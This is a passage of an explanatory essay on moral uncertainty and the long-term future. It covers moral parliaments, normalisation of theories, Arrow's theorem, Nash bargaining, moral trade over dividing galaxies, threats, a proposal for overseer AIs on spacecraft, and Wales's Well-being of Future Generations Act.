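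The risk of extinction while waiting matters more than what the delay wastes. Suppose that staying on one planet adds a 0.01% risk of extinction per century. Over 10,000 years, this adds up to about 1%, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself, and over a million years to about 63%. MacAskill's plan to reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero before the long reflection begins is therefore essential, and the remaining risk has to be far below 0.01% per century.

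One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* would rather humanity reflect while it settles space. Humanity would then be harder to destroy, and settlers could learn from trying different ways of life. But the first settlers would take our present moral mistakes with them, and people who later discovered those mistakes might be unable to call the settlers back.

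## Letting moral theories vote and bargain

People might still disagree after a long reflection, and some large decisions will come before anyone has finished reflecting. A single person can also be torn between moral theories. She might think the total view is probably right, but worry that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, and half believe that untouched planets have value in themselves. To work out what she should do, some philosophers treat the theories she finds plausible like voters in a parliament or parties to a contract.

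### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, imagined a parliament inside one person's head. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to her credence in it (how likely she thinks it is to be true). The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. A theory's delegates, even if few, can win on the issues they care about most by conceding others. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on existential risk.

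*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) added a voting rule called proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because each minority vote raises the chance of an option the majority dislikes. But a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that hardly any delegates supported. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates bargain and vote believing there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes wins.

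Suppose a person has to choose between three policies for space. Humanity could settle every planetary system it can reach, stay on Earth permanently, or settle only lifeless systems under strict laws against cruelty. She divides her credence between three moral theories, each of which scores the policies on its own scale.

| Policy | Total view (40%) | Suffering-focused view (35%) | Nature view (25%) |
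|---|---|---|---|
| Settle everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on Earth | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Limited settlement | 80 | 70 | 65 |

She could follow her favourite theory, the total view, and settle everything. But which theory is her favourite depends on how she counts them. If she noticed that the total view comes in two slightly different versions and gave each 20%, the suffering-focused view would become her favourite and she would stay on Earth, even though she had learned nothing new about space or suffering.

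She could instead pick her favourite option, the one most likely to be right. That is staying on Earth, since theories with 60% of her credence rank it first. Splitting a theory in two doesn't change this result. However, this method considers only which option each theory ranks first, so she would have to stay on Earth even if limited settlement scored 99 on all three theories.

The most popular method among philosophers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is true. The decision-maker multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results, as she would for an ordinary gamble. If we take the scores in the table at face value, settling everything scores 40, staying on Earth 60 and limited settlement 72.75.

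Without a deal, 40 delegates in the parliament would vote to settle everything and 60 would vote to stay on Earth. If a lottery decided the outcome, the total view's delegates could expect a score of 40 and the others a score of 60. Limited settlement gives the three groups 80, 70 and 65, so they all gain by agreeing to it. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the 60 could outvote the other 40.

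The deal has to be binding, because a nature delegate who broke it and voted to stay on Earth would raise the chance of her favourite policy by one percentage point, and every other delegate faces a similar temptation. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals but don't specify how the deals would be enforced. This omission matters little if the delegates are imaginary, but a great deal if they are real people.

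### The need for a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness favours limited settlement here only because we assumed that 100 points mean the same on every theory. If more is at stake on the total view, and its scores should all be ten times as large, settling everything gets 400, limited settlement about 361 and staying on Earth 60. If we multiply the suffering-focused view's scores by ten instead, staying on Earth wins with 375. The parliament reaches the same decision in every case, because each delegate compares scores only on her own theory's scale.

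There is often no obvious way to find the right scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate this with total and average utilitarianism. In a world with one inhabitant, giving her one more unit of wellbeing raises both the total and the average by one, so we might scale the theories so that they give this gain equal weight. But giving everyone alive today an extra unit raises the total by eight billion and the average by only one. The total view would then determine nearly every decision about population, even for someone who thought it was probably false. If we matched the theories in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view would dominate.

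One response is to normalise the theories, rescaling their scores so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, so that every theory's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how spread out all the scores are. To do this, we subtract a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

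These methods can favour different policies. Suppose someone choosing among six policies has 40% credence in a theory on which all that matters is whether a policy respects rights, and 60% in the total view. Policy D produces the most total wellbeing but puts everyone under permanent surveillance.

| Policy | Rights view | Total view | Expected score, equal range | Expected score, equal variance |
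|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 10 | 5 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | **0.64** |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.44 |

Both theories' scores have a range of 10. But the rights view puts every policy at one extreme or the other, while the total view puts four of the six in the middle, so the total view's standard deviation is about 2.9, compared with 5 for the rights view. Equalising the variance stretches the total view's scores relative to the rights view's, which is enough to make D win.

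Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use an example to show that giving theories equal ranges can go badly wrong. Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and she would still have to if her credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

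They also give a geometric argument for variance. We can treat a theory's scores for six options as the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point for such a theory. Equal influence then means equal distances, which means equal variances if we use ordinary straight-line distance. But if we measured distance by the largest difference on any single coordinate, we would equalise the theories' ranges instead, so the argument doesn't settle the choice between variance and range unless we already agree on how to measure distance.

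Normalising within a single decision can also let an option that no theory favours change which option wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals count morally. On the theory that they do, his first three applications score 10, 20 and 15, and on the theory that they don't, they score 10, 0 and 9. If he gives each theory 50% credence and rescales the scores so that both theories have the same range, the third application wins. Suppose he then receives a fourth application, for painful experiments on rats, which scores −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. This widens the first theory's range, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other applications on that theory, and the first application wins instead. Abdullah can avoid this by rescaling only over options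 that no other option beats on every theory.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects to giving moral theories equal influence. He argues that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that when two theories can't be compared, there is no fact about which implies higher stakes, and we still need an unbiased way to choose. This reply works only for such theories. If there is a correct scale for comparing two theories, giving them equal influence could require someone to ignore what she knows about the stakes.

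### Arrow's theorem and voting in circles

If scores are so hard to compare, we might use only the order in which each theory ranks the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has a serious defect. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, who may be people or theories. No rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

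- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works however the voters rank the options.
- **Ordering.** It produces a complete and transitive ranking. Whenever x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, x also ranks no lower than z.
- **Pareto.** If every voter ranks x above y, so does the rule.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the rule ranks x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
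- **Non-dictatorship.** No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs of options violates the second condition, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose a person is equally confident in three theories about settling space. On the first, settling now is best, waiting is second best, and giving up settlement forever is worst. On the second, waiting is best and settling now is worst. On the third, giving up is best, but if humanity is going to settle space at all, it should start now while it still can.

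| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Settle now | Wait | Give up |
| Second | Wait | Give up | Settle now |
| Worst | Give up | Settle now | Wait |

Two of the three theories rank settling now above waiting, two rank waiting above giving up, and two rank giving up above settling now. Whichever policy she chooses, two-thirds of her credence is in theories that rank another policy above it.

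The moral parliament also produces this cycle. When there are only two options and nothing else to trade, the delegates can't compromise, so each votes for the option they prefer and the majority wins. The parliament would therefore make the same three choices, one for each pair. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but think that almost any method that avoids fanaticism must have something like it.

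For theories that only rank options, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends the Borda rule instead. Under each theory, an option scores the number of options below it minus the number above it, and we weight these scores by credence. This always produces a transitive ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose theories with 60% of the credence rank the options A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A. With only A and B available, A wins. If C is available too, B wins by 0.8 to 0.4, although each theory's ranking of A against B is unchanged.

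MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the Borda rule by pointing to a flaw in its main rivals, which always pick an option that would beat every other head to head, if there is one. Under those rules, a person who becomes more confident in a theory can end up with an option that the theory ranks lower. The three philosophers don't recommend Borda for theories that also specify how much better one option is than another. In the first example about space, Borda would choose staying on Earth over limited settlement.

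Expected choiceworthiness avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of each theory's preferences, but this requires a common scale. If we normalise separately for each decision, the cycles return. With two options, the gap between better and worse is then the same size for every theory, so the option favoured by theories with the most combined credence wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore normalise across every decision a person might face. That person would then have to know how settling a galaxy compares with everything else she could ever do. They accept this difficulty because they are asking which choice is correct, and they leave the question of what people can use in practice for later.

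### Many small decisions or one large one

A parliament works better when its delegates have more to trade, so it matters which choices they consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to prevent extinction or to help homeless people near her. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, under which the money matters most, and a common-sense theory, under which not killing matters most. Each cell gives the utilitarian score, then the common-sense score.

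| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes the choices separately, each is a tie. Tossing a coin for each gives her a one-in-four chance of killing someone and then giving the money to homeless people, which is terrible on both theories. If she considers them together, she can let the two die and give the money to prevent extinction, which is nearly ideal on both.

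She could avoid all such mistakes by holding a single negotiation over every choice she will ever make, but nobody could plan a whole life that way. Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament only when the moral stakes are substantial and the options are fairly clear.

For space settlement, the outcome depends on how much the delegates decide at once. If they vote on one planetary system at a time, they can't trade living planets for lifeless ones, and if 60% of them want to leave each system alone, humanity will never settle any. They could make that trade by negotiating over the whole galaxy at once, but they would have to set its terms before anyone knew how many planets had life.

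### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a formula based on one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Bargainers start from a disagreement point, which is what happens if they can't reach a deal. The solution is the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ is the option's score on theory i, dᵢ is that theory's score for the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the credence in it. Every theory has to do at least as well as it would without a deal. With two equally likely theories, an option that gives both a gain of 4 beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by ten, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the solution doesn't depend on a common scale.

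It does depend on the disagreement point. In the first example about space, if each theory gets its worst score, 0, when the representatives fail to agree, the formula selects limited settlement. If they instead fall back on the lottery, with scores of 40, 60 and 60, it selects a gamble with about a 79% chance of limited settlement and a 21% chance of staying on Earth. Compared with the lottery, limited settlement gives the total view a gain of 40 but the others only 10 and 5, so their representatives have less to lose if talks fail and can hold out for more. Real negotiators can often find out what will happen if they walk away, but there is no such fact about theories in somebody's head, so we have to choose a disagreement point ourselves.

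Newberry and Ord hoped that a parliament would find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would miss. They consider two theories and two options, each of which is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. For example, A might score 100 and 0, and B 0 and 100, with credence split equally between the theories. If a compromise, C, scores 45 on both, then A or B always has higher expected choiceworthiness than C, however we scale the theories against each other. Newberry and Ord think that an option like C may still be more appropriate. But their own voting rule wouldn't select it, because delegates who expect a lottery between A and B each have an expected score of 50, so they would reject C. Their case is stronger if C scores 55 on both. The delegates would then accept C on any scaling, while C would have the highest expected choiceworthiness only if the two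 scales nearly matched.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar problem with charitable donations. James is unsure how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one cause, but many people in his position want to divide the money. The Nash formula can support dividing it in proportion to his credences. However, under the formula, tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause is just as good, because the expected scores are the same. People who want to hedge are unlikely to agree.

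The formula is less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same number doesn't increase its influence. But the disagreement point can still give an unlikely theory too much power. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and scores two options at 1 and 0, while another has 1% and scores them at 0 and 1. If failing to agree would mean human extinction, which the first theory scores at −1,000 and the second at −1, the formula selects the option that the second theory scores higher, because extinction is so much worse on the first theory's scale than on the second's.

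In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the coin toss and Jenny's two choices. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open. Expected choiceworthiness, suitably normalised, can provide most of what people hoped to get from the parliament, so the case for bargaining depends heavily on how much we dislike fanaticism and distrust common scales.

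### Splitting resources by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend people who divide their donations between causes. They develop an idea from Lloyd (2022), *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, in which each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares alone or make contracts with each other. If Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming children abroad and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens, she should give 60% of her money to the first and 40% to the second, since neither representative has anything to offer the other.

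The representatives do better by trading when their projects would cancel each other out. Suppose Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. Total utilitarianism favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism favours a contraception charity. If each representative spends half of Jane's money on her favourite, the two charities undo each other's work. Both theories count malaria nets as a lesser good, so the representatives would agree to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula to choose between contracts. They take separate spending as the disagreement point, which gives that point a clear meaning, at least when there is something to divide.

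Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. In these cases a lottery picks which theory decides, and each theory's chance of being picked equals the person's credence in it. The theories' representatives can make contracts before the draw. If a theory with 10% credence favours pushing, no contract can satisfy both sides, and there is a 10% chance that the man dies. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which the person does whatever the draw is most likely to select.

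Kaczmarek and colleagues respond to the problem of Jenny's two choices by saying that a person should consider together all the choices she can make now. Jenny can easily make both, so she should bargain over them as a pair. This works well for one person with two choices, but it is less clear what humanity as a whole can decide now. An agreement about the next thousand years may count as a decision only if later generations keep it.

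The approach also makes morality less demanding. Suppose George is fairly confident that he may spend his savings on a car, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give them to charity. Giving the money away is permissible on both views, so caution seems to require it. If George instead divides his savings between the views in proportion to his credence in each, he only has to give away the share for Singer's view. By the same reasoning, a 5% credence in strong longtermism would commit someone to spending only 5% of her resources on it, however many future lives were at stake. A total utilitarian would consider this an enormous waste, but many others would be relieved.

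### From one person to a whole population

A society could use these methods too, with seats in the parliament for the moral views of its citizens. It would first have to decide whether to count each citizen's favourite theory or average their credences. Suppose two citizens each have 60% credence in the total view and 40% in a suffering-focused view, and a third is certain of the suffering-focused view. The total view wins by two to one if each citizen votes for her favourite theory, but the suffering-focused view wins with 60% if we average their credences.

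Averaging uses more of what people believe, but it rewards certainty. If the two doubters had claimed to be sure of the total view, that view would have had 67% of the seats. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that this kind of misreporting can't happen when one person weighs several theories, because she already knows how each theory ranks the options. With real voters, supporters of the nature view could falsely claim that limited settlement was worth only 55 to them, less than they expected from the lottery, and refuse to agree until everyone else gave up more planets.

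Newberry and Ord admit that their voting trick would fail in a real parliament, because the delegates would find out that there was no lottery. The majority would then have no reason to compromise. A society could hold a real lottery instead, but if 1% of voters wanted humanity to die out and refused every deal, there would be a 1% chance of extinction.

Legitimacy also matters more between people. A government that overrules 10% of its citizens forces them to live with a decision they think is wrong, whereas I wrong nobody by overruling a theory I find 10% likely. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, connect the study of moral uncertainty with public reason liberalism, the view that laws must be justifiable to the people who have to obey them. On that view, a government can't justify a policy just by showing that it has the highest expected choiceworthiness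 by the government's own credences. Sepielli's objection also doesn't apply to voters, who can be treated unfairly, so the case for equal influence is stronger for citizens than for theories.

A society could also give seats to future people and animals. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, giving each of them a delegate would leave people alive today with fewer than one seat in 10,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an estimate that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so giving each insect a delegate would leave humans with less than one seat in a billion. Many of the future delegates would represent people who will exist only if a particular policy wins. Someone alive now would have to guess what they all wanted, as people who have tried voting on behalf of future people have had to do.

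A parliament of theories doesn't need these extra delegates, because some theories already take future people and animals into account. But their influence then depends on how many of us believe those theories. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that includes pigs but not clams, 10% in one that includes both, and 20% in one that forbids eating pork. The parliament would probably choose the curry. If Kira stopped believing that clams matter, the clams would lose their only delegates, even though nothing about them had changed.

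## Dividing resources between groups with different values

In a moral parliament, everyone has to live with the same decision. Humanity could avoid this by giving each group its own share of space and letting the groups trade. Environmentalists could then keep some planets wild while total utilitarians filled others with happy people, and neither side would have to persuade or outvote the other.

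### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes an agreement between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer, and she also cares about global poverty, but much less. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they consider much more important. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ.

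People on opposite sides of a dispute can also trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other. Rebecca would then expect the two campaign donations together to do as much good as $500 for gun rights, so she should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

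Some people have made trades like this. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states with Al Gore's supporters in safe states so they could vote for each other's candidate. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election and found large majorities open to moral trades about party politics and, to a lesser extent, abortion. People with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was that the other side would cheat, and many respondents also disliked the idea of bargaining over their principles.

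Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and she would find it even harder to know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Contracts can deal with cheating, but they can't show what somebody would otherwise have done. Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, because a person who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop.

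### Dividing the galaxies

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought applies moral trade to space. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get almost the best future they could want.

We can see why by imagining two groups dividing 1,000 galaxies. Group A is fully satisfied with ten galaxies, while Group B gets value in proportion to the number it controls. The table gives each group's result as a percentage of its best possible result.

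| Galaxies for A | Galaxies for B | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 990 | 100% | 99% |

A loses nothing by giving up 490 galaxies, but it has no reason to do so unless B offers something in return, such as a better location. If A cares only about ten particular galaxies and they are all in B's half, A can swap its own 500 for those ten, and both groups gain. Even if B starts with only 100 galaxies, a deal that leaves A with ten raises B's result from 10% to 99%.

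Groups might also differ in how patient they are or how much risk they will accept. One group might want resources soon, to help people who are already alive, while another is happy to wait. A group that doesn't mind risk could take distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

Group C also wants as many galaxies as possible but considers B's way of using them worthless. If C takes A's place, an equal split gives each group 50%, and a 600/400 split gives them 60% and 40%. The two percentages always add up to 100, so one group can gain only what the other loses. Tossing a coin for all 1,000 galaxies doesn't help, because each group's expected share is still 500.

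If B and C each think a galaxy controlled by the other is as bad as a galaxy they control themselves is good, an equal split has no net value for either. Like Rebecca and Christopher, they would both prefer any other use of the galaxies that they both consider even slightly good to an equal split.

### Hybrid goods

A "hybrid good" is Forethought's term for something that serves two views at once. For example, hedonists might care only about bliss, while objective list theorists care mostly about wisdom. They could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If a galaxy of such beings is worth 80% as much to each group as its own ideal galaxy, using all 1,000 galaxies this way gives each group 80% of the value it would get from controlling them all, instead of the 50% it would get from an even split. If it is worth only 40% as much, they should divide the galaxies.

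Two views are "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Views that look alike may not be resource-compatible. Suppose Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, so no act of worship satisfies them both. Either might find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two groups that start with equal shares can at most double their value through a hybrid good. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find one use of resources that is nearly ideal for all of them. The essay argues that larger gains are likely to come from moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, even if each cares only a little.

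Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person most wants to fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values. Everyone also values civilisations of happy people, wherever they are, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. If each person creates simulations of herself, she gets a value of 1. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, for a total value of 1,000.

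But each person would do slightly better, getting 1,000.999, if she filled her own galaxy with copies of herself and let the others create the happy civilisations. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and one that requires only 90% to sign gives each person a reason to let the others sign instead.

Forethought therefore favours sharing power widely and keeping a government that can tax people to pay for moral public goods. This is reasonable, but it loses part of the appeal of dividing resources, because a majority could tax everyone for something that a minority considers worthless, such as vast nature reserves, or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

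### Whether great wealth makes people generous

Trade would do more good, impartially considered, if many rich people wanted to promote the impartial good. The earlier example of a person who gives away nearly all of a trillion dollars suggests that they will. Her utility function is quasilinear, which means that she values each extra dollar she spends on herself less than the last, but values every dollar she spends on doing good equally.

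The same reasoning applies to any aim, moral or not, for which people always want more resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for her as 1,000, or want more galactic art installations than her rival has. Others will pursue an ideology they have never questioned.

MacAskill notes that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so although they give away only a small share of it, donations may make up 20–50% of what they spend. That small share is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, though nobody knows what they or their heirs will eventually do with the reinvested money.

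People might instead devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral aims. Forethought thinks this describes present behaviour fairly well, because people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely give a larger share of their money. If so, neither greater wealth nor cheaper moral public goods would change the fraction.

Even if the argument is right, it makes trade harder in one way. As Group A's members become richer, they may satisfy their modest wants and start to care about aims that have no limit. They would then want as many galaxies as possible, as Group B does, and the easy bargain would disappear. Forethought observes that Nash bargaining could give very different results now and after people have become extremely rich. This is a reason to bargain early, but people who bargain before they have reflected may give up resources they later wish they had kept.

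### Threats

Unlike trade, threats don't leave both sides better off by their own standards. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never existed.

Even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade if people carried them out. Suppose groups use ten of the 1,000 galaxies to carry out threats and use the other 990 perfectly. If a galaxy of the worst things is as bad as an ideal galaxy is good, the total is 990 − 10 = 980, which is still close to the best possible. If bad things count 100 times as much, the total is 990 − 1,000 = −10, which is worse than leaving all 1,000 galaxies empty. Someone who would never make a threat could also lose most of her resources to people who would,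 even if nobody carried one out.

Laws against blackmail and extortion might help, but it is hard to say which demands they should forbid. For example, people can lawfully ask for money by saying they will be sad without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats, though they admit they haven't studied the subject closely. There is little public research on threats, partly because discussing them can make them more likely.

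Their forecast depends on which view of value is correct. For each view, the table shows whether they expect trade to produce a mostly great future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best feasible future.

| Correct view of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Limited; good and bad things offset each other; bad things don't count much more | Likely | Likely |
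| Limited; good and bad things offset each other; bad things count much more | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Limited; good and bad things counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | More hopeful |
| Unlimited; bad things don't count much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups' aims are unusually compatible | Unlikely |
| Unlimited; bad things count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

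These forecasts assume that at least one person in a million comes to hold the correct view and wants to act on it, and that those people have enough power to trade. A dictator could exclude them, and a majority could ban whatever they value most. Arguments like those behind these forecasts raised MacAskill's estimate of how much of its potential value the future will achieve if humanity survives, from less than 1% to the 5–10% he gives in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*. He thinks partial moral agreement followed by trade is the most likely way to get close to the best future, but he doesn't expect it to succeed.

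Forethought also recommends giving a small share of resources to each view that is easy to satisfy. Twenty groups like A would need only 200 of our 1,000 galaxies, leaving 800 for everyone else. This seems sensible for anyone unsure which view is right, though groups would have an incentive to exaggerate how much they need.

### Who gets a share

Trade can improve on the starting shares, but it can't make them fair. Ord assumes that people accept only deals they prefer to having no deal. A group that starts with nothing will therefore accept almost anything, while a group that starts with all 1,000 galaxies can demand a lot for each galaxy it gives up.

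Humanity could let people keep whatever parts of space they reach first, but they might then waste enormous amounts of energy racing each other. Dividing space according to present wealth would make today's inequalities permanent.

Giving everyone alive an equal share of space seems fairer, but the shares might not stay equal. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within about a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. A ban on selling galaxies would prevent this kind of concentration, but it would also prevent the trades that make dividing space worthwhile. If new people receive shares too, someone who can copy himself could claim thousands of shares.

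New kinds of minds might receive nothing. In *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, Dickens (2025) imagines beings called Welfareans, who have far more wellbeing than humans can. He thinks the best future would be full of them, but they can't ask for a share because they don't exist. Most people might be happy with a small part of space and leave the rest to Welfareans, but Dickens expects other groups to want the rest for their own descendants or religion. He guesses that Welfareans will get only a tiny part of the universe, and that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could have been.

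Trade might give the Welfareans more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that people with altruistic aims will be ten times as common among those who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. Suppose 1% of people want to create Welfareans. If everyone with modest aims is satisfied with ten galaxies in total, and the others divide the remaining 990 equally, the Welfareans' supporters make up 10% of that second group and get 99 galaxies. That is far better than Dickens fears, but it depends on the guess and on equal starting shares. The supporters would also have to agree on which beings to create.

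Digital minds that already exist could be in a similar position if they own nothing. Forethought hopes that people who care about them will pay everyone else to treat them well, which may be cheap. But the digital minds' welfare would then depend on other people's willingness to pay, and a group could demand higher payments by threatening to mistreat them. Giving them resources or legal rights would protect them better, though humans would first have to agree on which digital minds can be harmed.

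### Living under another group's values

Dividing space gives each group control of its own territory, but it doesn't protect the people who live there. A child born in a galaxy run by religious fanatics has not agreed to any trade, and may have no way to leave. People elsewhere also care how she is treated. Pelc points out that people who trade over tastes can be glad that others want different things, but people who trade over moral views would rather everyone agreed with them. People who think torture is worse than any loss of happiness can't be satisfied with their own territory if a neighbouring group uses its territory for torture.

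Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a minimum set of rules for everyone, developing a suggestion from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry an AI far more capable than humans and powerful enough to overrule the colonists it travelled with. The AI would stop them from seizing other people's territory, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves.

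The AI has to be present in each galaxy because galaxies are so far apart. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may not find out for two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. An AI in each place could check that both were keeping their promises.

Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks to this plan. A bad set of rules might last forever. If all the AIs had the same design, a single flaw could endanger every colony, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The AIs would probably have to monitor every large industrial site and inspect how people used their computers. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the agreed rules.

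The rules would also leave many people unprotected. A ruler who enslaved a few million people might not cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so the AI would let him continue. Humanity could add a ban on slavery and a right to emigrate, and most groups would probably accept both. They would find it harder to agree on whether to forbid wild ecosystems full of suffering animals, or digital servants designed to enjoy their work. They would have to settle at least some of these questions before the first spacecraft left.

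## A Welsh law and laboratory votes on behalf of future people

Rules for the first spacecraft would bind future people who had no say in them. Governments already make smaller decisions of this kind whenever they build a motorway or drain a wetland. Wales has a law about how to make such decisions, and researchers have run experiments in which one group decides how much to leave for the next.

### The Well-being of Future Generations Act

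The National Assembly for Wales passed the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which requires public bodies to pursue the economic, social, environmental and cultural wellbeing of Wales. The Good Lobby (2026), a civic campaign group, says that a 2014 national conversation called "The Wales We Want" informed the law. The Caerphilly Observer reported the account of Mick Antoniw, a politician who scrutinised the bill at an early stage. He said it began as a sustainability bill, but nobody could define sustainability, so its drafters settled on "future generations", a term he thinks may be just as vague.

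The Act sets seven goals. Wales should become prosperous, resilient (which mostly means healthy ecosystems), healthier, more equal and globally responsible. It should also have cohesive communities and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. Politicians can revise the goals. In April 2024 they replaced "decent work" with "fair work" in the definition of a prosperous Wales (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025).

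The Act now covers 56 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that maximise its contribution to the goals, and must meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. To do this, it has to think long term, prevent problems, involve the public, work with other bodies, and consider how its objectives affect all seven goals. The duty to future generations limits what people today may take, as the sustainability criteria in climate economics do, but the Act gives no test for when a public body has taken too much.

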